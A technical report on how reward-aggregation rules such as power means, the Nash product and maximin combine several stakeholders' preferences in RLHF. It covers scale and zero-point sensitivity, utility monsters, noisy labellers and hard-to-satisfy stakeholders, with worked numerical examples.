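# Hard-to-satisfy, noisy and strategic stakeholders in egalitarian reward aggregation

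## How several people's rewards become one training objective

Reward aggregation is the step in training an AI system where developers combine the wishes of several people or groups, called stakeholders, into one quantity for the system to maximise. Developers can maximise the stakeholders' average satisfaction, the satisfaction of the worst-off stakeholder, or something in between. Rules near the worst-off end are called egalitarian, and they prevent small gains for many people from outweighing a disaster for one. However, they give influence to whoever has the lowest measured satisfaction. The model may really serve that person badly, but she may also be impossible to please, pretending to be dissatisfied, or more satisfied than the developers' measurements suggest. Rules near the average have trouble instead with people whose satisfaction varies very widely. How much any of these people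 can change the model can be calculated, and the result depends on how developers turn satisfaction into a number.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers take a language model that already writes fluent text, have it write two responses to the same prompt, and ask a person which one she prefers. They use many such choices to fit a reward model, a function that gives every response a score. Then they train the language model to produce responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

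The link between choices and numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that a person with reward function r picks response A over response B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal rewards, the probability of choosing A over B is one half. It rises to about 0.73 if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 0.95 if A's reward is higher by 3. Fitting the reward model means finding the function r under which the recorded choices are most probable.

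The formula depends only on the difference r(A) − r(B). Someone with rewards 2 and 1 chooses exactly as she would with rewards 102 and 101, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Comparisons determine reward differences but not the zero point, which developers have to assume. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) requires a known base policy (a policy is a rule for producing responses) to earn the same constant on every reward function. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) assumes an "outside option" that every user values at zero. Either convention may be reasonable, but people's choices cannot show that two people are equally content with the base policy or the outside option.

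The missing zero is harmless for a single person, since adding a constant to all her rewards doesn't change which response is best. With several people, the usual way around the problem is to ignore who made which comparison and fit one reward model to the pooled data. Aouad and colleagues use two options to show how this can go wrong. Suppose 70 percent of users prefer option 1 to the outside option by one unit of reward, and the other 30 percent prefer the outside option by M units. The pooled model ranks option 1 higher however large M is, because a stronger preference can only push a choice probability closer to 1. Users in the majority choose option 1 with probability 0.73, so it wins at least 0.7 × 0.73, or about 51 percent, of the comparisons. Yet its average reward falls without limit as M grows.

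So pooling is an aggregation rule too, one that nobody picked deliberately.

### Keeping the stakeholders apart

*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) sets up the alternative, a multi-party version of RLHF in which the data record which party made each comparison. A party is a lasting source of preferences, either one individual or a stakeholder group for which several annotators answer. In the paper's motivating example, half the population has rewards of 1, 1/2 and 0 for responses A, B and C, and the other half has rewards of 0, 1/2 and 1. When the comparisons are pooled, the two halves cancel and all three responses look equally good, so chance may select A or C and leave half the population with a reward of 0. Developers who know both reward functions can see that B gives everyone 1/2.

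(Knowing the reward functions is not quite sufficient. The average is 1/2 for A, for B and for C. To single out B, the developers also need a rule that cares about distribution.)

Zhong and colleagues first estimate a Bradley-Terry reward function for each party. They assume that all these functions depend on a small set of shared features, so data from one party improve the estimates for the others. They then look for the single policy that maximises a chosen function of the parties' expected rewards. Because the estimates are uncertain, they score each policy by the least favourable rewards consistent with the data. They prove an upper bound on the shortfall from the best policy that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons per party. The bound shrinks at the same rate whether developers maximise the average, the product or the minimum of the expected rewards,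 but errors may still do more damage under one rule than another.

In a small simulation with 24 parties in three clusters, Zhong and colleagues' method came closer to the best policy as the data grew, while models fitted to pooled comparisons stayed well short of it at every sample size. Zhong and colleagues state openly that their guarantees assume parties don't answer strategically, and much of what can go wrong with egalitarian objectives happens when parties do.

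### The power mean

The functions from which Zhong and colleagues choose belong to one family, the power means. For n stakeholders with positive rewards r_1, ..., r_n and an exponent p, the power mean is

M_p = ((r_1^p + ... + r_n^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 the power mean is the plain average, which utilitarians favour. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of the rewards. Maximising the geometric mean is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms of the rewards, or their product, which is called the Nash product after John Nash's work on bargaining. As p falls towards minus infinity, the power mean approaches the lowest reward, and the objective becomes maximin. For two stakeholders with rewards 1 and 4, the power mean is 2.5 at p = 1, approaches 2 as p approaches 0, is 1.6 at p = −1, and approaches 1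 as p falls towards minus infinity. Exponents above 1 would favour unequal distributions, so welfare functions use only exponents up to 1.

Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, traces the power-mean family to axioms from welfare economics. Among them is the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving some satisfaction from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement as long as the two do not change places. Any ranking of outcomes that satisfies these axioms agrees with a sum of powers or a sum of logarithms. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, list monotonicity, symmetry and independence of scale among the properties that single out the power means. Under independence of scale, multiplying everyone's rewards by the same factor leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but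 the ranking can still change if only one person's rewards are rescaled.

Because the rewards have no fixed zero point, adding a constant to all of them can change which response wins. Suppose response D has rewards 1 and 8 for the two stakeholders, and response E has rewards 3 and 4. The products are 8 and 12, so E wins at p = 0. If we add 10 to every reward, which no comparison could detect, the products become 11 × 18 = 198 and 13 × 14 = 182, so D wins. Zhong and colleagues add a constant to all rewards to keep them positive, and they note that a different constant may lead to a different best policy. A very large constant makes every finite exponent behave like the average.

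Shifting everyone's rewards by the same amount doesn't change which response ranks highest at either end of the range, but shifting only one person's rewards can change the ranking under maximin. For example, raising the first stakeholder's rewards by 5 changes D's rewards from 1 and 8 to 6 and 8, and E's from 3 and 4 to 8 and 4. The response with the higher minimum changes from E to D, while D has the higher average both before and after.

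*APPA* (2026), a method for training on separate groups' preferences without pooling their data, avoids part of this difficulty by aggregating rewards through the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Like power means, this family of rules includes the minimum as a limiting case. It accepts negative rewards, and adding the same constant to every group's rewards does not change its ranking. Unlike power means, however, it depends on the scale of the rewards, and adding a constant to only one group's rewards still changes that group's weight.

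Papers give similar names to parameters that run in opposite directions. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) write the exponent as 1 − α and call α the degree of inequality aversion, so a higher α is more egalitarian. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), on when a generative AI tool should question its user, does the same with γ. Xiong and Singh use p as the exponent and say it represents "the degree of fairness", although lower values of p favour the worst-off. From here on, "low" and "high" describe the exponent p, and inequality aversion means 1 − p, so a low exponent means high inequality aversion. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (2026) likewise uses a smaller p for stronger aversion to unequal outcomes.

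### What one more unit counts for

Suppose a change in the model would give stakeholder i a little more reward, or stakeholder j the same amount. Which does more for the objective? The answer comes from the derivative of the power mean, which *Population-Robust Feature Selection via Generalized Welfare Optimization* (2026) states for the version with unequal population weights. With equal weights it is

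∂M_p / ∂r_i = (1/n) × r_i^(p−1) × M_p^(1−p)

The factors 1/n and M_p^(1−p) are the same for everybody. Dividing i's derivative by j's removes them, so a unit for i counts

(r_i / r_j)^(p−1)

times as much as a unit for j. Let i have reward 1 and j reward 4. At p = 1 their units count equally. At p = 0 the worse-off person's unit counts 4 times as much, at p = −1 it counts 16 times as much, and at p = −2 it counts 64 times as much. Each further step down multiplies the ratio by 4 again, and in the limit only the worst-off person's units count.

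An egalitarian wants this result, provided the numbers 1 and 4 describe how the two people really fare. But the formula gives the same 64 to 1 ratio whether the 1 is a true reward, an estimate from little data or a made-up number.

### What a change of scale does

Multiplying all of one stakeholder's rewards by a positive constant c, while leaving everyone else's unchanged, changes her term in the sum from r^p to (cr)^p, which equals c^p × r^p. The objective therefore ranks policies as if her rewards had stayed the same but her term had weight c^p and everyone else's had weight 1.

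The marginal weights give the same result and explain it. After the change, whatever the model does for her produces c times as many units of reward. But her total reward is also c times higher, so each unit counts only c^(p−1) times as much as before. The product of these two opposing effects is c^p, so the exponent p determines which is stronger.

When p is positive, the extra units outweigh the higher level, so a larger scale brings more influence. A tenfold scale is worth a weight of 10 at p = 1 and about 3.2 at p = 1/2. When p is negative, the higher level dominates, and the stakeholder gets less weight because she appears well off. The same tenfold scale cuts her weight to 1/10 at p = −1 and to 1/100 at p = −2, so she would need a smaller scale to gain influence. The section on misreported rewards proves that more weight never lowers its holder's reward. At p = 0 the two effects cancel,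 because the logarithm of cr is log c + log r, and log c is a constant that no policy can change. This is why the report later discusses the Nash product, which is the p = 0 case, as a defence.

Everything else about influence under a power mean builds on this rule, but it covers only multiplication around a fixed zero point. Adding a constant to someone's rewards is a different operation, as D and E showed, and so is changing how her outcomes compare with one another. In the maximin limit, c^p is no longer a usable number, because it goes to zero for any c above 1 and to infinity for any c below 1. The direction of the effect stays the same, since scaling a person's rewards up takes her out of the worst-off position and scaling them down puts her there.

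### Two stakeholders and a model to divide

A small example turns weights into outcomes. Two stakeholders want different things from a model, say terse answers and thorough ones. A share x of the model's behaviour goes to stakeholder 1 and the remaining 1 − x to stakeholder 2. Stakeholder 1 gets a1 units of reward per unit of share and stakeholder 2 gets a2, so the rewards that enter the objective are

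r_1 = a1 × x and r_2 = a2 × (1 − x)

At the best division, moving a little more of the share either way must gain nothing. For p below 1 and other than 0, that condition reads

a1^p × x^(p−1) = a2^p × (1 − x)^(p−1)

and rearranging it gives

x / (1 − x) = (a1 / a2)^(p / (1 − p))

The formula also holds at p = 0, where maximising the product x × (1 − x) gives equal shares. The numerator p in the exponent comes from the scale rule, which gives stakeholder 1 a relative weight of (a1/a2)^p. The factor 1/(1 − p) measures how strongly the division responds to that weight, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. The table below uses a1 = 4 and a2 = 1.

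| Exponent p | Relative weight of stakeholder 1 from her larger scale | Her share x | Rewards of stakeholders 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 and 0 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.80 | 3.2 and 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 and 0.5 |
| −1 | 1/4 | 0.33 | 1.33 and 0.67 |
| −2 | 1/16 | 0.28 | 1.14 and 0.72 |
| minus infinity | no finite value | 0.20 | 0.8 and 0.8 |

At p = 1 the formula no longer applies, but stakeholder 1 gets the whole model because each unit of share yields more reward for her than for stakeholder 2. At the other end, stakeholder 2 gets four fifths of the model because he needs that much for his reward to equal hers.

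The example assumes that reward is linear in the share. This is a strong assumption, because people often care most about the first few concessions. If reward grew with the square root of the share instead, stakeholder 1 would get 16/17 of the model at p = 1, and stakeholder 2 would still get 1/17. At the maximin end, the same change would make the division more lopsided, and stakeholder 1 would get only 1/17. The sign of p would still determine whom the larger scale favours, and p = 0 would still give equal shares, so linearity affects only how unequal the shares are.

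### Averaging before or after aggregation

A language model answers many prompts and often samples its responses at random, so each stakeholder's reward varies. Developers can average each stakeholder's rewards first and then apply the power mean to these expected returns, or they can compute the power mean across stakeholders for each response and then average the results. Both methods give the same objective when p = 1, but they can favor different policies when p < 1.

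A policy might choose with equal probability between a response that gives two stakeholders rewards of 9 and 1 and a response that gives them 1 and 9. Each stakeholder's expected return is 5, so the power mean of the expected returns is 5 at every exponent. This is higher than the 4 scored by a policy that always gives both stakeholders 4. If the power mean is instead applied to each response separately at p = 0, each unequal response scores only 3, the square root of 9 × 1, and the policy that always gives 4 and 4 scores higher.

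Kim and colleagues consider the power mean of expected returns more suitable when developers run a policy many times and rewards accumulate, and the expected power mean preferable when a single run matters most. The power mean of expected returns seems right for most chatbot use, where a person who gets an unhelpful answer today will ask again tomorrow, but it seems less suitable where one bad response does lasting harm.

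Published work differs on whether to apply the welfare function before or after taking expectations. Zhong and colleagues apply it to expected values. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024), which models an AI system that makes policy for a whole society, computes a power mean of citizens' utilities in each resulting state and then takes the expectation. *When to Ask a Question* also measures welfare over realised outcomes.

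The sharing formula holds for the power mean of expected returns, or for a model that divides every response between the stakeholders in the proportion x to 1 − x. If x is instead the fraction of responses that go wholly to stakeholder 1, each response leaves one stakeholder with zero. Computing the power mean for each response before averaging then gives every division a score of zero for p at or below 0, and for p between 0 and 1 the best division gives everything to the stakeholder with the larger scale. An objective that looks egalitarian can therefore stop being so when the power mean is taken before the average.

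### How much the exponent matters in practice

Researchers have applied such objectives to language models for several years. Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind asked small groups of people in the UK to write down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter model drafted 16 candidate consensus statements, a reward model predicted how much each participant would agree with each one, and the system put forward the statement with the highest welfare. The researchers assumed "for simplicity" that agreement scores are comparable between people. Using any exponent other than 0 depends heavily on this assumption.

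*GTAlign* (2025) used a power mean of the user's welfare and the language model's own welfare as a training objective. Xiong and Singh fine-tune for several objectives, such as safety and helpfulness, using a weighted power mean with any exponent up to 1. They recast the problem as a series of steps that each need only a weighted sum, which greatly reduces the computation needed for low exponents.

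The evidence on whether the exponent changes much is mixed. Bakker and colleagues tested the choice of welfare function in an extra experiment and found no reliable difference in either average or minimum agreement. Kim and colleagues report that small changes in the exponent p can produce dramatically different policies. The settings probably explain much of this. Bakker and colleagues used sixteen statements, all drafted to win broad assent, so changing the aggregation rule could make little difference. Kim and colleagues studied, among other cases, a health programme that can reach only some of its beneficiaries, so more attention to one age or education group means less for another. They computed three policies for the programme that treat the groups quite differently. For any exponent the staff choose, at least one of the three reaches at least 60 percent of the best attainable welfare.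 The exponent matters when stakeholders compete for something scarce, which is also when a person has most to gain from a reward that is unusually large, unusually low or untrue.

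## Stakeholders with very intense rewards when the exponent is near one

If developers train a model to maximise average reward, a stakeholder whose reward rises steeply enough can determine all of the model's behaviour. Philosophers call such a being a utility monster. The term comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which uses the idea to argue against utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most total well-being.

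Nozick presents utilitarianism as a matrix in which each row is a policy, each column is an organism, and each entry is the utility (net pleasure or happiness) that the organism gets from the policy. A utilitarian chooses the policy whose row has the largest sum. With stakeholders in place of organisms, this is reward aggregation at p = 1, because the sum and the average rank policies identically when the set of stakeholders is fixed. All columns have equal weight, but a column whose entries differ widely has more influence on which policy is chosen. Nozick considers the extreme case of beings who get "enormously greater gains in utility from any sacrifice of others than these others lose". Utilitarianism then seems to require everyone else to make the sacrifice, which he finds unacceptable.

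A monster is defined by its gains, so it need not be well off to begin with. In the sharing example, stakeholder 1 is a monster because a1, the reward she gets per unit of share, is large. A monster need not be exotic either. Nozick points out that people could be "utility devourers" in relation to animals, if each sacrifice of an animal always gave people more utility than the animal lost.

### Monsters made of many minds, and digital ones

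Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, replaces the single being with an enormous population, Z, whose members have lives barely worth living, with nothing in them but "muzak and potatoes". If Z is large enough, its total happiness exceeds that of ten billion people who all live very well, so anyone who wants the largest total must prefer Z. Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion, and he calls Z another utility monster.

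Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that technology could produce real utility monsters. They consider that term pejorative and instead use "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They describe nine ways in which digital minds might qualify. If such minds can be conscious, fast hardware might let one live through thousands of subjective years in a calendar year. They might also need little energy. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Some might feel stronger pleasures than humans can. Shulman and Bostrom reason that a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal improves that chance nearly as much per second, so evolution favored a capacity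 for more extreme pain than pleasure. Engineers could build minds without that imbalance.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two different paths. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, yet the first path on their list is rapid copying, which increases the number of digital minds without making any one of them more intense. This objection matters for power means because intensity and numbers affect the objective differently. Multiplying one stakeholder's rewards by c gives her term a weight of c^p, as the previous section showed. A group of m stakeholders with identical rewards adds m identical terms to the sum, so its weight is m at every exponent.

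Suppose ten people want terse answers, one wants thorough answers, and all eleven get one unit of reward per unit of the share that suits them. The best division is then

x / (1 − x) = m^(1 / (1 − p))

with m = 10. The ten get 99 percent of the model at p = 1/2, 91 percent at p = 0 and 76 percent at p = −1, and their share falls to one half only in the maximin limit. So p = 0, which cancels a difference of scale completely, still lets numbers count. Many people would say that they should count, since ten users do have a better claim than one.

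This calculation assumes that the ten enjoy their share jointly, as people can enjoy the same style of answering. Money, however, has to be divided among the recipients. Even maximin then gives all eleven people equal amounts, and the group of ten receives ten elevenths at every exponent below 1. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same effect with a universal basic income. If fast-multiplying digital minds had as good a claim to it as humans, an equal payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live on. They conclude that most reasonable moral views face this problem to some degree, including views that reject utilitarianism.

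### Small differences of scale near p = 1

A single intense stakeholder can dominate without superhuman powers. The ratio of the two stakeholders' shares is the ratio of their scales, a1/a2, raised to the power p/(1 − p). The table gives stakeholder 1's share for two values of a1/a2. In the last two columns, reward grows with the square root of the share instead of linearly.

| Exponent p | p/(1 − p) | Ratio 4, linear | Ratio 1.1, linear | Ratio 4, square root | Ratio 1.1, square root |
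|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.999996 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.54 |
| 0.99 | 99 | almost 1 | 0.9999 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 1 | no finite value | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

At p = 0.5, the shares stand in the same ratio as the scales, 4 to 1. At p = 0.9, the ratio of the shares is the ratio of the scales raised to the ninth power, which leaves stakeholder 2 with about four millionths of the model. In the linear case, then, p = 0.9 gives the worse-off almost no protection against a fourfold difference in scale, though developers might choose it expecting the average with a modest safeguard for them.

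The quantity p/(1 − p) grows without bound as p approaches 1, so any ratio above 1 eventually gives stakeholder 1 nearly everything. A 10 percent advantage gives her 0.70 of the model at p = 0.9 and all but a ten-thousandth of it at p = 0.99. At p = 1, giving her the whole model leaves stakeholder 2 with nothing, yet it raises the average reward by less than 5 percent, from 0.525 under an even split to 0.55. If slightly different measurements of the scales had given him the 10 percent advantage, he would have received the 0.70 at p = 0.9 instead.

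Diminishing returns soften this effect considerably. If reward grows as the share to the power s, with s between 0 and 1, the exponent in the formula becomes p/(1 − sp), which stays finite at p = 1, where it equals 1/(1 − s). With the square root, s is 1/2 and the exponent never exceeds 2, so a stakeholder with a 10 percent advantage gets a share of at most 0.55. With s = 0.9, the exponent can reach 10, and a stakeholder with a fourfold advantage again gets practically the whole model. The training penalty for moving far from the original model probably also softens the effect when an extreme division would require a large change in behaviour.

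The softening also depends on whose returns diminish. Suppose stakeholder 2's reward grows with the square root of his share, while stakeholder 1 gets 4 units per unit of share however much she already has. At p = 1, stakeholder 2 receives 1/64 of the model, compared with 1/17 when both have diminishing returns. In *A Bestiary of Utility Monsters*, Barta (2021) classifies monsters by how their utility grows with resources. When a monster's utility rises at a constant but low rate, resources go to others until their marginal gains fall to the monster's rate, and the monster gets the rest. Barta worries much less about beings that can get enough, such as giants who get as much nutrition from each pound of food as two small people would, but eventually feel full and leave the rest.

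### Where a large reward comes from

In the sharing example, a1 is a number with no stated cause. Stakeholder 1 may have a large a1 because the model's behaviour actually affects her more. Someone who relies on the model's answers to manage her medication has more at stake than someone who wants livelier small talk, and a developer may be right to count the first person's reward at four times the second's.

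The large number may also come from an arbitrary unit. If one team records satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 4 and another records it from 0 to 1, merging their data produces the ratio of 4 even if the people do not differ. Decision theory has no natural unit that would correct this. In the standard construction, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a utility function represents how someone chooses between gambles, and multiplying all her utilities by a positive number changes none of those choices. As Shulman and Bostrom note, the strength of a preference therefore has meaning only relative to the same agent's other preferences.

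Rewards fitted to comparisons might seem safer, because the Bradley-Terry model fixes a unit for everybody. But that unit is the randomness of a person's choices. Suppose her true rewards for responses A and B differ by d, and let τ (tau) measure how noisy her choices are, through inattention, haste or vague criteria. She then picks A with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d / τ))

The fit uses only how often a stakeholder picks A, so it recovers d/τ, the ratio of what she has at stake to her noise, and cannot separate the two. Because the outside option is fixed at zero for everybody, halving her noise doubles her whole fitted reward function, just as doubling what she has at stake would.

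A modest difference in consistency can make one labeller appear more intense than another. A labeller who picks the better response in 73 percent of comparisons gets a fitted reward difference of 1. Another who has just as much at stake but picks it 98 percent of the time gets about 4, the same ratio that gave stakeholder 1 four fifths of the model at p = 0.5. Picking it 75 percent of the time instead of 73 is enough for a ratio of 1.1. If a labeller is perfectly consistent, no finite reward difference fits her choices best, because a larger one always makes them more probable. How intense she appears then depends on when training stops or how strongly the developers penalise large values.

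All this can happen when people answer honestly (a separate section covers deliberate exaggeration). A labeller may be consistent because she cares a great deal, but also because she works slowly, knows the subject, or follows a simple rule such as always choosing the shorter answer.

Groups' fitted rewards also differ because some groups agree more than others. Suppose every member of a group prefers A to B by 4 units. The group's fitted difference is then 4. If a quarter of the members instead prefer B by 4 units, the group picks A about 74 percent of the time and its fitted difference drops to 1.05. Part of that drop is legitimate, because the members' average difference is now only 2. The rest comes from fitting one reward function to people who disagree. Near p = 1, a like-minded group therefore gains more influence relative to a divided one than its members' interests would justify.

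With a single pooled reward model, consistency lowers a user's weight instead of raising it. Aouad and colleagues prove that, when the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled fit points in the direction of a weighted average of users' preferences, with each user weighted by the average variance of her choices. On a given pair, someone who picks one response 73 percent of the time has a choice variance of about 0.20, and someone who picks it 98 percent of the time has one of about 0.02. In the limit, the pooled fit ignores the most consistent users. Aouad and colleagues consider this undesirable because they regard these users as the people who care most, or who have "the most informed opinion". These two descriptions call for different treatment, because being better informed about a response doesn't mean having more at stake in it. Fitting each stakeholder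 separately, as Zhong and colleagues do, avoids underweighting consistent labellers, but a positive exponent then gives them extra weight whether they care more or merely label more carefully.

### Replies to the monster

A convinced utilitarian can accept the monster's claim. If it really gains more than everyone else loses, refusing it resources makes the world worse, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of such beings could be a moral catastrophe. For the population version, *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* defends the conclusion as true. Barta observes that nobody objects in milder cases, such as when a dying patient gets more of a doctor's time than a patient with a minor injury. This reply seems strong when interests really differ, but it doesn't apply to differences that come from units or careful labelling. Anyone who relies on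 it needs evidence of intensity from outside the comparisons, and must also accept that stakeholder 2 may lose the whole model to a rival with a 10 percent advantage.

Shulman and Bostrom do not argue for giving the monster everything. They compare giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, and a compromise that gives super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. The compromise is about 99.99 percent as good as the best option by a utilitarian standard, and it may still be more than 90 percent as good as humans keeping everything by an ordinary human standard, because digital minds would make the world astronomically rich. In the sharing example, p = 1/2 produces the same division when one party gets about 10,000 times as much reward per unit of share as the other. However, the argument for the compromise depends on that growth in wealth. A model's behaviour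 doesn't grow in that way, so a user whom it serves in one answer out of 10,000 gets nothing of value.

Parfit replied that we can't test a moral principle on Nozick's monster because we can't imagine it. For the monster to produce the greatest sum by taking all of mankind's resources, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's, and he argued that we can't imagine such a life "even in the dimmest way". He did accept cases that are merely impossible in practice as tests. For example, someone who believes that only the prevention of suffering matters must think it best if all life on Earth ended painlessly, and she can't defend her view by saying that nobody could bring this about. Z is also impossible in practice, but Parfit thought we could imagine it by picturing a drab life and then very many of them. Some people answer that nobody can imagine such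 large numbers either. Parfit (2016) denies that this is why most of us find the conclusion repugnant.

Barta objects that a monster is a problem for a theory even if it is only possible, and that someone may one day build one. He argues instead that nobody can be obliged to do the impossible, so a theory that demands infinite resources for a monster must be wrong. But he admits that the monster can be redefined as a being that uses all the resources there are. A monster in the sharing example needs no more than that, because the shares always add up to 1. What we can imagine also has little bearing on training. Parfit's reply doesn't change the arithmetic of the average, which already causes problems at a ratio of 1.1.

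Another reply is that the description of the monster is meaningless. If utilities only record each person's own choices, it makes no sense to say that one person's utility is larger than another's. This seems correct for monsters with superhumanly strong preferences, but it does not apply to a being with more intense pleasures, at least if the intensity of pleasure is a fact about minds that could in principle be compared. The reply also makes the average of several people's utilities meaningless. To train on an average, a developer has to put the rewards on a common scale, and whoever ends up with the largest numbers on that scale has the monster's influence. Methods that give everyone an equal say, discussed in a later section, mostly prevent this, but Shulman and Bostrom point out that they might give a digital thermostat the same weight as a complex mind.

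Developers can also lower the exponent p. Suppose they want stakeholder 2 to keep at least a tenth of the model. With linear rewards, p can be no higher than about 0.96 if the ratio of scales is 1.1, 0.61 if it is 4, and 0.24 if it is 1,000. Any p between 0 and 1 therefore keeps his share at a tenth or more only up to some ratio, although it never reaches exactly zero. He keeps at least half at every ratio only if p is 0 or lower.

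Even these limits assume that a stakeholder who gets no share has a reward of exactly zero. With p = 1/2, a1 = 4 and a2 = 1, adding one unit to both stakeholders' rewards raises stakeholder 1's share in the best division from four fifths of the model to all of it. Comparison data cannot rule out that extra unit.

Choosing a lower exponent means accepting less weight on real differences in intensity as well as on false ones. At p = 0, the person who depends on the model for her medication gets the same half she would get if she had little at stake, and below zero she gets less.

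## Stakeholders who are hard to satisfy when the exponent is low

An exponent of 0 or below prevents the model from serving almost only one stakeholder with intense preferences, but it also gives extra weight to people whose rewards are low, even if the model can do very little for them. This causes problems even when everyone reports honestly and developers measure every reward exactly, as the following examples assume. Poor estimates, which the next section covers, make these problems worse.

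A person can be hard to satisfy because she gets little reward from each unit of share. Pummer (2013), in *The Ethics of Distribution*, gives the example of a disabled child for whom $10,000 buys only a tiny fraction of the medical supplies she needs, while a millionaire might get a lot of pleasure from the same sum. A person may also be hard to satisfy because the highest reward the model can give her is low. Or she may start from a low level but gain as much from the model's help as anyone else.

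The sharing example can represent each of these cases. In the table, x is again stakeholder 1's share, and the last four columns give the share of stakeholder 2, the one who is hard to satisfy.

| Stakeholder 2's difficulty | Reward of stakeholder 1 | Reward of stakeholder 2 | p = 1/2 | p = 0 | p = −1 | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little reward per unit of share | 4x | 1 − x | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
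| Low ceiling | x | 1 − x, but never above 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | anything from 0.10 to 0.90 |
| Low starting level | 1 + x | 0.1 + (1 − x) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Only the top row changes steadily with the exponent. Going from p = 0 to maximin raises stakeholder 2's reward from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers stakeholder 1's from 2 to 0.8, so she loses four units for every unit he gains. If he got only 0.01 units per unit of share, maximin would give him 99.75 percent of the model, and both of them would end up with a reward just under 0.01. At p = 0 he would get half the model, and she would have a reward of 2. (Whether he is responsible for having such expensive tastes is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

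Small differences in scale distort the shares much less here than near p = 1. With linear rewards and a negative exponent, the ratio of the shares never exceeds the ratio of the scales, so a stakeholder whose reward per unit of share is 10 percent lower than the other's gets at most about 53 percent of the model.

A low starting level has the same effect at every exponent below 1. Both stakeholders gain equally from a unit of share, so their rewards add up to 2.1 however they divide the model, and any aversion to inequality makes both rewards 1.05. Even p = 0.99 gives stakeholder 2 a 95 percent share. An egalitarian has little reason to object, because stakeholder 2 starts out badly off and gains as much from each unit of share as stakeholder 1 does.

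### When sharing cannot make people equal

A stakeholder with no share of the model often still gets substantial reward from elsewhere. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) studies a planner with a limited budget who repeatedly decides which patients to help, for instance which people with diabetes should get a blood-sugar monitor. The problem is called restless because the patients' health keeps changing whether or not the planner acts. The paper considers two groups with utilities C(b + 1) and ε(b + 1), where b is the budget a group receives, C is very large and ε (epsilon) is very small.

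Suppose C is 100, ε is 0.01, and the planner has two units of budget. Maximin gives both units to group 2, which produces utilities of 100 and 0.03. Giving both to group 1 would have produced 300 and 0.01. Maximin therefore gives up 200 in utility for group 1 to gain 0.02 for group 2, and the groups remain very unequal. As Killian and colleagues point out, the maximin solution can be arbitrarily far below the largest possible total and also arbitrarily unequal. A less extreme exponent may not help. At p = −1, group 2 still gets the whole budget whenever C is more than nine times ε. At p = 0, each group gets one unit.

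Maximin permits this much waste, but an egalitarian objective needn't cause it. In a simulation of diabetes care built from public data, Killian and colleagues found policies that made outcomes three times more balanced across groups and still achieved 90 percent of the largest possible efficiency gain.

### When the worst-off person cannot gain any more

Suppose one person has a reward of 0.1 and everyone else has a reward of 1. A unit of reward for her counts 10^(1 − p) times as much as a unit for anyone else, which is 10 times at p = 0, 100 times at p = −1 and 1,000 times at p = −2. That weight matters only while she can still gain. If 0.1 is the most she can get, her term in the sum is constant, and the best policy depends on what the others can get.

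So a low ceiling reduces the others' rewards only a little if she reaches it quickly, as stakeholder 2 does in the table with a tenth of the model. It reduces them a lot if her reward rises slowly towards it. At p = −2 the best policy is the one with the smallest sum of 1/r². Raising her reward from 0.09 to 0.1 lowers her term from about 123.5 to 100, which is enough to justify cutting ten other people's rewards from 1 to 0.55. Together they lose 4.5 units so that she can gain 0.01. Developers could instead measure each person's gain relative to the most she could attain, one of the common scales discussed later.

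Maximin has a different problem with ceilings. In the table, stakeholder 2 reaches his maximum reward of 0.1 with a tenth of the model and gains nothing from more. The lowest reward is 0.1 whether stakeholder 1 has 0.9 or 0.1, so maximin ranks all these divisions equally, even the one that wastes eight tenths of the model. In training, the usual penalty for moving away from the original model would break the tie, and stakeholder 1 would get whatever share required the least change.

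Leximin, short for lexicographic maximin, corrects this. Developers maximise the lowest reward, then hold it fixed while they maximise the second lowest, and so on. Chen and Hooker (2020) describe this procedure in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, where they call it leximax. Leximin gives stakeholder 2 his tenth of the model and stakeholder 1 the rest. With three people, it ranks rewards of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.6 above 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, because the second lowest is higher.

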